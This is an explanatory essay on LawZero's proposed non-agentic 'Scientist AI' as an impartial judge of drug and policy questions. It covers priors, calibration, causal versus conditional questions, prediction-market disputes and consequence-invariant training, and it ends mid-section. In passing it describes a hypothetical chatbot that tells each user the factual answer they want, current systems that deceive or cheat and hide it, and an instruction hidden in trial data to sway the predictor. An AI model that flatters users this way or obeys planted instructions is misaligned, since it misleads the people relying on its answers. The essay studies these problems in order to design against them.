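# Using a non-agentic AI to judge scientific hypotheses and policy questions impartially

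## What is proposed, and what it means to have no stake in an answer

A non-agentic AI answers questions but does not pursue goals or act to bring about outcomes. Some researchers want to build one that could judge disputed factual claims in science and public policy without favouring any answer. The best-known design is the Scientist AI from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives examples of what people might ask the system: whether a spacecraft will achieve orbit, whether a drug will effectively treat a lung disease, and whether a policy will decrease carbon emissions.

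The central component of the design, the predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, given the results of two trials, it might return 0.6 for the statement "this drug reduces flare-ups in patients with this lung disease". A separate component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the predictor to score. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the predictor to be neutral. The generator may produce one-sided arguments, as long as the predictor weighs them impartially.

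The spacecraft question is the easy one because physics settles most of it, regardless of who paid for the rocket. The people who know most about the drug and the policy usually have something to gain. The manufacturer ran the drug's trials, and the ministry that drafted the policy also modelled its effects. LawZero offers the prospect of an expert that has nothing to gain from the answer.

### What makes a system an agent

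Fornasiere and colleagues break agency down into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. A system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two. The reasoning is that even a highly intelligent system cannot affect anything without affordances, and that without goals it has no reason to use even wide affordances to favour one outcome over another.

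A system that judges drugs and policies has to be kept non-agentic mainly by limiting its goals, because limiting its affordances still leaves it with influence. Even a predictor that can only output a probability has one affordance, its answer, and that affordance is large if a health service uses the answer to decide whether to buy a drug.

Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal more broadly than ordinary usage does. A chess engine has a goal because it plays to win, but so does a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, if its designers have artificially given one class double weight. Suppose a designer trains a system to judge drugs and penalises it twice as heavily for underrating a drug that works as for overrating one that does not. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the system scores best by doubling the odds, so it reports a two-in-three chance that a drug works when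 the evidence supports an even chance. Its answers are biased even though it makes no plans. Equal weights remove this bias, because the training then rewards only a match with the observed cases.

A stake here is anything in a system's training or purpose that makes one outcome in the world better for it than another. According to LawZero, a language model trained only to predict the text in its training data has no stake, at least relative to that data. Fornasiere and colleagues add that developers can easily give it one afterwards, through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback or the software they build around it.

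A predictor with no goals of its own can still know a great deal about the goals of others. To forecast whether a carbon levy will cut emissions, it has to anticipate what drivers, power companies and the next government will do, including which firms will overstate their costs and which will move production abroad. For the drug question, it has to account for patients who skip doses and sponsors who choose flattering comparisons. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal paper behind the design, therefore distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that shades its predictions to influence events. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

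Bengio thinks today's chatbots combine the two. Developers train them first to continue human text and then to give answers that people rate highly. In a spring 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he argued that both stages leave implicit goals in the model, and that it only ever answers a question with what a person would say. He and his co-authors call their own predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They hope to achieve this with a training process that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

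Only the predictor itself has that property. If someone asks it how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve some goal, and then takes the action most likely to succeed, they have built an agent out of it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he intends to build an agent roughly this way later, with the same kind of safety guarantees.

### Degrees of belief

What does 0.6 mean when there is only one such drug, and it either works or it doesn't? The number expresses a degree of belief, that is, how strongly the available evidence supports the statement. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a degree of belief when new evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

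P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the starting belief, or prior. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

In an invented example, one in five drugs of this type works, a trial of a working drug succeeds 80% of the time, and a trial of a useless one succeeds 5% of the time by luck. Out of 1,000 such drugs, 200 work and 160 of those pass their trial, while 800 do not work and 40 of those pass anyway. In total 200 drugs pass and 160 of them work, so the posterior probability that a drug works, given that it passed, is 80%.

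Someone who started with a prior of one in twenty instead of one in five would get a posterior of about 46% from the same trial. Neither person has made an arithmetic mistake, and neither needs a stake in the result for their answers to differ. A posterior always depends on a prior and a body of data, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior their predictor aims at can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a faulty set of candidate models. The real system would only approximate that posterior, because computing power is limited. They also require that whoever sets the prior and assembles the data does so on purely epistemic grounds. Someone who rigged either could steer the answers without giving the predictor a stake in them, and the paper's safety argument does not cover that case.

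Outsiders can check a predictor's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often things happen. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true. Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. In the example above, one that answered "20%" for every drug, without looking at any trials, would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Bengio also wants the system to give an interval around each probability, showing how reliable it estimates that probability to be, so that it can decline a question when the interval is too wide.

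### What "impartial" can mean

Fornasiere and colleagues write that a non-agentic model would let people "impartially evaluate scientific hypotheses and questions". Being impartial can mean having no stake in the outcome, treating equal evidence equally, or staying neutral between values. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, though people tend to assume that they come together.

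A model trained only to predict medical text, most of it in English, would have no stake in whether the lung drug works. Yet it might give the drug a 70% chance of working when it reads the trial report in English and 55% when it reads a faithful Portuguese translation, because it has seen less Portuguese. If asked whether the drug is "worthwhile", it might also follow its sources in valuing extra months of life above easier breathing, which is a value judgement that no trial can confirm.

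By contrast, the classifier with the doubled weight treats equal evidence equally, because it always gives two drugs with the same evidence the same number. But it has a stake by LawZero's definition, and its designer has also taken a side on values by deciding that missing a good drug is twice as bad as endorsing a useless one.

A system can also be neutral between values without being impartial about facts. For example, developers might reward a chatbot for pleasing its users. When asked whether a carbon levy is worth the cost, the chatbot declines to rank the climate above household bills. But when asked how much the levy will cut emissions, it tells an environmental campaigner 12% and a haulage firm 4%. It has a stake in its users' approval, so it changes its factual answers to get it.

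LawZero's design aims to remove the AI's stake in the answer. Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", but they spell out only that the prior, the model class and the data determine the output, and that the effects of the answer play no part in it. The predictor will treat equal evidence equally only to the extent that the prior and the data are not slanted, and the Portuguese example suggests how easily they can become slanted without anyone intending it.

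Bengio and colleagues promise very little about values, and this seems right. LawZero's preparation of the data would turn a sentence such as "Red is the best color" into a record that a particular person said so. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, and they restrict their accuracy argument to claims that are determinately true or false, so the predictor is suited to judging whether a levy will reduce national emissions by 2035, but not whether the levy is fair. "This drug effectively treats the disease" is a borderline case until somebody decides what counts as effective. Scientists' interests shape the questions science asks, and Fornasiere and colleagues regard that partiality as a condition of responsibility, so they do not want human scientists to imitate the machine. They hope only that the machine can be something close to a disinterested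 witness.

### From oracles to LawZero

The idea predates the organisation. In the early 2010s, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and others discussed "oracle AI", a system of perhaps superhuman intelligence that its makers would confine to answering questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, work on oracles assumed a fully formed superintelligence and tried to contain it. They would rather train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. The risk with containment is that the system gets around it, whereas training may leave behind a preference that nobody notices.

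*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) set out the first full proposal, without equations. Its Scientist AI had a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Bengio and his colleagues expected it to speed up research in fields such as healthcare, screen the proposed actions of other AI systems for harm, and help people build even more capable AI safely. As the title suggests, they wrote the paper out of fear of AI agents. They welcomed the design's use as an impartial judge of hypotheses but wanted it mainly for other reasons, and this has affected what LawZero has chosen to build first.

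According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Logic, in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, put the figure at a reported US$30 million, which is about the same if Be Giant meant Canadian dollars. In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named drug discovery as one field its system could help. In July 2026, the month the formal paper came out, LawZero (2026) received computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. The largest commitment came on 16 September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million. LawZero (2026) plans to spend it on more researchers, dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin.

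This work has not yet produced a trained Scientist AI that outsiders can examine. The formal paper lists requirements for preparing the data but gives no finished algorithm that meets them. Its safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes. Its accuracy results hold in the limit of ever more data and computing power, and it leaves corrections for finite amounts of either outside its scope. The paper therefore gives no margin of error to a doctor deciding how far to trust an estimate of 0.6 about a lung drug.

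In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin asked whether LawZero could train a "scrappy" first version within months, or at least within a year. Bengio said that was exactly the plan, but conceded that the mathematics would probably not apply to such a version because it would not meet all the conditions. He also said that LawZero would first have to show on a small scale, by fine-tuning or with smaller models, that honesty improves and capability does not suffer. He expected companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for the large system only after that.

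By late November 2026 no such demonstration had appeared on LawZero's *Research* page. The page listed the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview and an experiment testing whether existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, which is far from judging drug trials. The page may be incomplete, since it omitted the formal paper of July, but Be Giant, in an admiring article of 10 November, likewise put the first working products in 2027.

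According to Be Giant, the system's first job will be to screen the actions of other AI systems, so those products will not be aimed at the lung drug or the carbon levy. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted its research programme towards shorter-term goals after the year's advances in AI capabilities. He said the aim was to show sooner that a different way of training can avoid producing systems that cheat and hide it. For now, any evidence on how well a machine can judge a drug or a climate policy has to come from ordinary language models and forecasting systems, which their developers did not train to LawZero's specification.

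## Putting the question so that evidence can answer it

"Will this drug work?" is too vague for a predictor, or anyone else, to answer with a probability. The drug might help patients in the early stages of a lung disease but not those already on oxygen. It might beat a placebo but not the treatment patients already take. Two people can agree on every number in the trial reports and still disagree about whether the drug works, because they mean different things by "works".

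LawZero's design rules out such questions by restricting the predictor to valid statements, which Bengio and colleagues define as statements that assert a property of the world and are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, even though nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid unless someone adds context.

That repair can go wrong if we confuse a record of what someone said with a claim about what is true. Bengio and colleagues record who made the remark about red, but in one passage they also turn it into a claim that the speaker prefers red. If the speaker was joking, the record is true but the claim may be false. The same mistake is easy to make with a drug. "The manufacturer states that the drug is effective" is a valid statement and almost certainly true, but a doctor wants to know whether the drug helps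 patients' lungs.

Suppose patients with this disease lose an average of 200 ml of lung capacity a year. A usable version of the question might be: "In adults with moderate disease who start treatment in 2027, 150 mg of the drug twice a day, added to standard care, reduces the average loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks by at least 50 ml compared with a placebo added to standard care." This wording specifies the patients, the dose, the comparator, the endpoint (the measurement by which a trial judges the drug), the size of the effect and the date. The date matters because standard care improves, so a drug that adds to it in 2027 may no longer do so ten years later.

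Somebody has to choose the 50 ml figure, and that choice depends on what patients would notice and value. Using a word such as "safe" involves the same kind of choice, but less visibly.

A good predictor can answer a vague question without revealing that the question was vague. Bengio and colleagues want it to express any ambiguity as uncertainty, so that it does not settle confidently on the wrong reading. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% probability that the drug reduces flare-ups and a 30% probability that it slows the loss of lung capacity by 50 ml. A predictor that gave the two readings equal weight would answer "will it work?" with 60%. The doctor could not tell from that number whether the evidence was mixed or the question was ambiguous.

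### A successful trial and a useful drug

Investors often ask whether a trial will reach statistical significance. A result is usually called significant if a useless drug would produce a difference between the groups at least that large in fewer than 5% of trials. The answer therefore depends on how many patients the trial enrols as well as on the drug.

For example, suppose the yearly loss of lung capacity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 250 ml. A drug that slows the loss by 20 ml would reach significance about 95% of the time in a trial with 4,000 patients in each group. A drug that slows it by 60 ml would reach significance about 40% of the time with 100 patients in each group. Someone who chose between the drugs by their chance of a successful trial would pick the less effective one.

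One advantage of the question about significance is that the trial's report will settle it on a known date. Nobody ever observes a drug's true average effect, so the claim that it is at least 50 ml is a latent statement, one whose truth people have to infer from evidence. The report would also settle whether the trial found a difference of at least 50 ml. That question is a poor substitute for the claim about the drug, because in the smaller trial the 20 ml drug would reach that mark by chance about one time in five. It is better to ask about the trial and the drug separately and give each question its own probability.

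### Cutting emissions compared with what

The placebo group in a trial shows roughly what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. A country that introduces a carbon levy has no placebo group, so anyone asking about the levy's effects has to state what they are comparing it with.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year, and closures of old coal plants would bring that down to 85 million by 2035 without the levy. With the levy, it emits 80 million. If we compare 2035 with today, the levy appears to have cut annual emissions by 20 million tonnes, when it cut them by only 5 million. In a fast-growing economy, emissions might instead rise to 104 million with the levy and 110 million without it. The same comparison would then make the levy appear to have failed, even though it cut emissions by 6 million tonnes.

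A better statement would be: "If the levy takes effect in 2028 at €80 a tonne and stays in force, national greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 will be at least 5% lower than they would have been without it." It should also specify whether emissions from imported goods count, because otherwise a steelworks that moves abroad could be counted as a cut in emissions. Part of the statement will stay latent even after 2035, because it compares emissions with and without the levy, and at most one of these can be measured.

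### Seeing a policy and imposing one

Even a well-specified question can go wrong because "if" can introduce either something we observe or something we do. The question "If we impose the policy on a region, how likely are its emissions to fall?" is about the policy's effect. Its answer can be very different from the answer to "If a region has adopted the policy, how likely are its emissions to fall?", which is about what we can infer about a region from the fact that it adopted the policy.

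Take 1,000 invented regions, half of which already had falling emissions. Of those, 80% adopt a policy, compared with 20% of the rest.

| Regions | Number | Emissions fall in |
|---|---|---|
| Falling trend, adopted | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Falling trend, did not adopt | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| No falling trend, adopted | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No falling trend, did not adopt | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Emissions fall in 390 of the 500 regions that adopted the policy (78%) and in 160 of the 500 that did not (32%), a gap of 46 percentage points. But within each kind of region, the policy raises the chance of a fall by only 10 points. If a government imposed the policy on all 1,000 regions, emissions would fall in 60% of them, compared with 50% if it banned the policy everywhere. Most of the 46-point gap arises because regions already doing well were more likely to adopt the policy.

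Statisticians write the observed figure as P(fall | policy) and the figure for imposing the policy, the interventional probability, as P(fall | do(policy)). *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) gives a standard definition of the "do" operator: it forces a variable to take a value and deletes every causal influence on that variable. Here it cuts the link between a region's trend and its decision to adopt. If the trend is the only thing that affects both adoption and emissions, then

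P(fall | policy) = Σ P(fall | policy, trend) × P(trend | policy)

P(fall | do(policy)) = Σ P(fall | policy, trend) × P(trend).

The formulas differ only in the weights. Among adopters, 80% had a falling trend, which gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Among all regions, 50% had one, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

This problem remains even when the predictor has no stake in the answer. If a minister writes only "this region adopted the policy" into the context, 78% is the honest and perfectly calibrated answer. But a minister who took the gap between 78% and 32% as the policy's effect would overstate that effect more than fourfold.

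One remedy is to add the region's trend to the context too, which reduces the gap to 10 points. That works only if the person asking knows everything that affects both adoption and emissions. The other remedy is to ask the interventional question outright. LawZero gives a question about policies as an example, but the formal design does not fully cover such questions. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer "do" questions about the release of its own predictions, but not about levies or drugs. They also acknowledge that "do" expressions lie outside their model's formal language, and leave that for later work. The requirement has yet to be extended to policies, but this looks feasible because the hypotheses that the predictor weighs are already causal models, and Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on interventional statements drawn from pieces of such models.

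### The dispute over conditional markets

People have argued for years about whether betting markets can get round the same problem. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A conditional market refunds everyone if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make government decisions, a system he calls futarchy. For example, a parliament considering a levy would run one market on national welfare if it adopts the levy and another on welfare if it doesn't, then choose the option with the more favourable price.

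The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these markets estimate P(A | B) when the decision maker needs P(A | do(B)). Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk as chief executive, but they have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fired him, that would suggest the rumour was true, so traders would expect a low share price if he were fired, even though they think the firing itself would help. The earliest fully general version of the objection that Dynomight knows of is a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

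Letting the market make the decision would keep anyone's hidden motives out of it, but prices can still favour the worse option. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the market closes, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract for heads and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better one to flip, but if the truth about B may come out before the close, a contract on B is the better buy. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organisers flip it and the holder wins. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and the holder gets a refund.

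Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, then set up this market for real, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts. He arranged to reveal which kind of coin B was 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, the prices were right because everyone knew the answer.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the early prices were badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then decides. He says he has discussed this "decision selection bias" since 1999, and his slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing the moment of decision just beforehand,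 and offering "wait" as an option when the timing is open. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack.

The regions example supports him on that point. Traders who already know a region's trend learn nothing more from its decision to adopt the policy, so they would price a fall in emissions at 90 cents with the policy and 80 cents without it. But his condition is hard to meet, because traders have to know everything relevant that the decision makers know. In the comments on Dynomight's post, Hanson said only that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional. He took no position on which kind, and he did not claim that prices always converge on the causal probability.

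Another commenter defended the markets on narrower grounds. Someone who pushes coin B's price above A's just before the close, without knowing the truth about B, has bought a 59% flip, so traders have no incentive to overpay when their bid would change the decision. On this view, the market can overprice options that have little chance of winning and still pick the best one. I find this persuasive for a last-moment trader, but it does little to help anyone who wants to read the prices as probabilities.

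Hanson suggests a more reliable fix, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept. In the regions example, 25 of the 500 adopters would lose the policy, and emissions would fall in 17 of those 25, or 68%. Comparing this with the 78% for regions that kept the policy gives the true 10-point effect. The method works only if the market refunds bets on non-adoption wherever the rejection was not random. Otherwise, the 25 are pooled with the regions that never wanted the policy, and the figure for regions without the policy is about 34%, hardly better than the original 32%.

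Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward traders for misreporting. Traders do best by reporting honestly if every option keeps some chance of selection and the market scales up the payout for unlikely ones, so that an option with a 5% chance pays 20 times as much as one certain to be chosen. This fits with Dynomight's theorem that no payout formula can guarantee honest bids if the market always cancels bets below some price, because traders then have no reason to reveal what they believe about the cancelled cases. To keep traders honest, a government must therefore occasionally carry out a policy it expects to be worse. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem in general, and cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that even a neutral, fully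 informed trader can sometimes profit by getting a worse option chosen.

A predictor without a stake would avoid the part of this problem that comes from traders chasing profits, but it could still give a conditional answer to someone who wanted a causal one. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model answered 62% if the United States legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that Congress would pass one only after some great shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would make heavy damages likely.

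FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company reports that the resulting reasoning seems as good as a great human forecaster's, but gives no measurements. It says the method works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A foundation choosing whether to fund a trial of the lung drug could meet all these conditions, but a carbon levy would not, because a parliament votes on it and the next one can repeal it.

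### Questions about how people behave

FutureSearch also tells its forecaster to count other people's reactions among the consequences of a decision. Most of a levy's effect comes from those reactions. Yet Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a safe public version of the Scientist AI might need only two restrictions. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form LawZero reserves for known information when preparing its data, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents.

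Taken literally, the second restriction would exclude one of LawZero's own sample questions, whether a policy will decrease carbon emissions. The example from Fornasiere and colleagues suggests a narrower aim. They want to stop users from asking what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD, because answering would turn a neutral predictor into a source of expert instructions. A rule against asking what a skilled person would do in one's place would block that question but still allow the one about the levy.

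The narrower rule still leaves awkward cases. A ministry that gets a probability for the levy will want to know how many drivers are predicted to switch to trains and how many steelworks to move abroad. These are questions about agents. Bengio and colleagues say the system can explain an answer by returning the intermediate statements behind it, and for a levy many of those would be predictions about behaviour. Removing them from the public interface would prevent the ministry from checking the part of the forecast most likely to be wrong, but keeping them would let users learn about agents' behaviour by asking about emissions.

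Past data are also least reliable for that part of the forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships estimated under one policy can fail to hold under another because people adapt. For example, drivers who ignored small, temporary rises in fuel prices for years may buy electric cars once a levy looks permanent. A predictor that had learned only how emissions changed with past prices would miss this, so the predictor needs a model of why drivers act as they do.

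Fornasiere and colleagues also propose a filter that would fit these cases better than a ban on the subject. A second copy of the system would estimate how likely each answer is to cause significant harm, and block the dangerous ones. It would probably allow an answer to the question about drivers but not to the one about the chemist. Other requests would be harder to judge. If someone asked which households a levy would anger most, a ministry might use the answer to design rebates, and a political campaign might use it to find targets.

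## Training a predictor to have no stake

A carefully worded question about the lung drug is of little use if the system answering it is biased. LawZero wants to prevent that bias during training instead of correcting a finished model. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the formal paper, describes two main design choices. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues turn these choices into a list of requirements, described below in the order in which data would pass through the system.

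### Recording who said what

A model trained to predict the next word of a drug manufacturer's brochure learns something about the drug, but it also learns to write like the manufacturer. Contextualization rewrites the brochure so that the record is true even if the brochure is wrong. For example, "The drug halves flare-ups" becomes "The manufacturer's brochure of March 2026 stated that the drug halves flare-ups". Bengio and colleagues call this kind of record a communication act, and it includes the source, place of publication and date. They use plain factual wording only for direct measurements, the output of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate, and they record everything else as communication acts.

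The rewriting also weakens instructions hidden in the data. If a sponsor hid the words "rate this drug highly" in a trial report, the predictor would receive a record that the report contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give only partial protection, because an attacker could target the rewriting software.

Measurements can be hard to separate from claims. A spirometer, which patients blow into to test their lungs, produces a measurement, but the predictor would receive that measurement in a file the trial's sponsor compiled. If the pipeline records the readings as measurements, the posterior treats them as certain, so no later evidence can cast doubt on them, even if the sponsor made them up. If it records them as the sponsor's claims, the predictor can assign some probability to fraud but has less solid data to learn from.

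Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks and extra uncertainty to handle rare errors in the records. They also let the pipeline's designers decide that some scientific statements count as factual, which could introduce a slant even if no one alters the predictor. Outsiders can't check which statements the pipeline would count as factual until the algorithm is finished.

### From reports to facts

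If every claim is attributed to its source, the predictor trains only on records of what people said. It might then predict very well what people say about drugs but very poorly what the drugs do. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to treat the truth of each reported claim as a latent statement. Whenever a query involves a report that asserts X, the system must also consider whether X is true.

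The Explainer, which fills the role of the generator in LawZero's overview, proposes these latent statements, and the predictor estimates how likely they are. For the brochure, the Explainer has to propose "the drug halves flare-ups" and might add "the company counted only patients who finished the treatment". During training, the system adjusts the probabilities of these unobserved statements according to how well they account for the records it has. This lets it learn about the truth of claims that nobody in the data measured directly.

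When someone asks a question, the predictor can answer immediately or take a slower route through the Explainer. On the slower route, the Explainer suggests latent statements that bear on the question, and the system averages the predictor's answers over the ways they could turn out. For a single latent statement Z, this means

Q(y | x) = Q(y | x, Z) × Q(Z | x) + Q(y | x, not Z) × Q(not Z | x),

where Q is the predictor, y is the statement in question and x is the context. The number of possible latent statements is enormous, so the system can only sample a few of them. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's suggestions to a proof sketch, which can make us more confident in a theorem even if we don't trust its author, as long as we can check the steps.

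### Ten reports and one press release

Suppose that 10% of drugs like this one work, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and that ten news articles report that this one does. Each article doubles the odds, because an outlet is twice as likely to report success for a working drug as for a useless one. If the ten outlets investigated independently, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 9, and the probability that the drug works is 99%. If all ten copied the same press release, they count as one report, so the odds double once, to 2 to 9, and the probability is 18%.

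Contextualization alone does not determine which of these answers the predictor gives. Given ten records of the form "this outlet said the drug works", the predictor will still reach 99% if it treats the outlets as independent. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet were flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, contextualized data would teach a model about the people making the claims without necessarily drawing it towards their view. This is true only if the model has a better explanation for the number of claims than that the Earth is flat.

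The Explainer's job is to find such an explanation. Suppose it proposes that all ten articles rely on one press release, and the predictor initially gives this a 50% chance. Suppose also that an independent outlet reports success 80% of the time for a working drug and 40% of the time for a useless one. Ten independent outlets would then all report success about 11% of the time if the drug worked, and about once in 10,000 times if it didn't. Ten copies always agree with each other. The agreement is therefore strong evidence of copying, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of copying from 50% to 98%. The averaged answer is

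0.98 × 18% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 20%.

Even a predictor that started with only a 5% suspicion of copying would end up at 44%, far below 99%.

The rules require the Explainer to consider whether the drug works, but not to consider the press release. If it never does, the predictor may answer 99% even though it has no stake in the drug. Bengio and colleagues rely on training to prevent this, because the predictor will fit the data poorly if the Explainer keeps missing shared sources. The dates in the records should also help, since ten articles that appear within hours of a press release look like copies.

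### An objective with one solution

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. The formal paper adds a third change. LawZero would set the predictor's network to random values instead of starting from an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network has no coherent goals, because a lasting goal requires many coordinated choices that are very unlikely to arise by chance.

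Prototypes fine-tuned from existing models would lack this advantage, because those models have already learned to imitate people, including their goals. Bengio and colleagues still think experiments with these prototypes could provide evidence that the approach improves safety and reasoning.

Training then lowers a score, J, that measures how far the predictor Q is from the posterior P_n, where n is the number of records in the dataset. Bengio and colleagues require that

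J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

Only one set of predictions can earn the best score, so two predictors with different slants cannot tie for it. Training on human approval does not guarantee a single best answer, because people may like several incompatible answers, including flattering ones. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues concluded that more computing power should make their system safer as well as more accurate, because it brings the predictor closer to the single optimum. They contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when developers train them with more computing power.

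However, nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a realistic dataset, so training can't compare the predictor's answers with the right ones. It has to look for answers that conflict with each other or with the data. For example, suppose a predictor assigns a 98% probability to the ten articles being copies, and an 18% probability to the drug working if they are. It cannot consistently assign a 99% probability to the drug working overall, because even if the drug were certain to work when the articles are not copies, the total would be below 20%. Beliefs can be consistent and still all be wrong, so the prior and the data have to select one consistent set. Bengio and colleagues state what J must achieve but do not give a complete formula for it.

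### No credit for consequences

Even with an honest target, training might give the predictor a preference. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this through consequence invariance, which rules out any signal that rewards or penalises a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between saved versions of it.

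Suppose LawZero lends two versions of the predictor to two governments. One government sees a favourable forecast, introduces the carbon levy, and emissions fall. LawZero must still choose between the versions by measures calculated on the original, fixed dataset. It cannot choose that government's version because emissions fell. Nor can it choose that version for forecasting more accurately after release, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. The new emissions figures can go into a larger dataset for a later training run, where they count as ordinary records.

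The predictor can still learn about consequences. Wiblin, summarising the interview, compares it to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so its answer depends only on the current question and context. If it understated a drug's chances in one answer, it could not store an instruction to overstate a rival drug's chances in a later one. Any plan spanning several answers would have to be built into the network from the start and work regardless of the order of the questions.

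Bengio and colleagues also give consequence invariance a mathematical definition. They consider every way of shuffling possible futures, σ, that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If ν is the probability that a training step turns one predictor into another, then training is consequence-invariant when

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}).

If we swap the labels on two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior, training should proceed the same way, with only the labels swapped. If training favored one of those futures, the swap would change more than the labels.

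To illustrate the same symmetry for a predictor, Bengio and colleagues use a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Published forecasts affect the marker, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker is below +5, and 25% whenever it is above. But a predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right must give the same chance of a right move at −3 as of a left move at +3. The predictor steering towards +5 fails this test because it forecasts a 75% chance of a right move at both points. A predictor that steers the marker towards zero passes, because it forecasts 75% at −3 and 25% at +3. They acknowledge that the definition does not catch a goal that happens to respect the symmetry.

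For an impartial judge, the definition's dependence on the prior matters more. The shuffles only swap futures that the prior treats alike. If whoever set the prior favoured the lung drug, no shuffle simply exchanges its success with its failure, so the test cannot detect the bias. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is neutral only to the extent that the prior is even. They prefer a broad prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions of the world, but a description's length depends on the language used. They also concede that outsiders would struggle to certify consequence-invariant training from a system's answers alone.

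### Epistemic caution

A judge that wrongly says 99% does more damage than one that admits it doesn't know. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution to rule out this kind of false confidence. They pick a small number ρ, such as 0.1, and count a query as a failure if

- the predictor says more than 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or
- the predictor says less than ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ.

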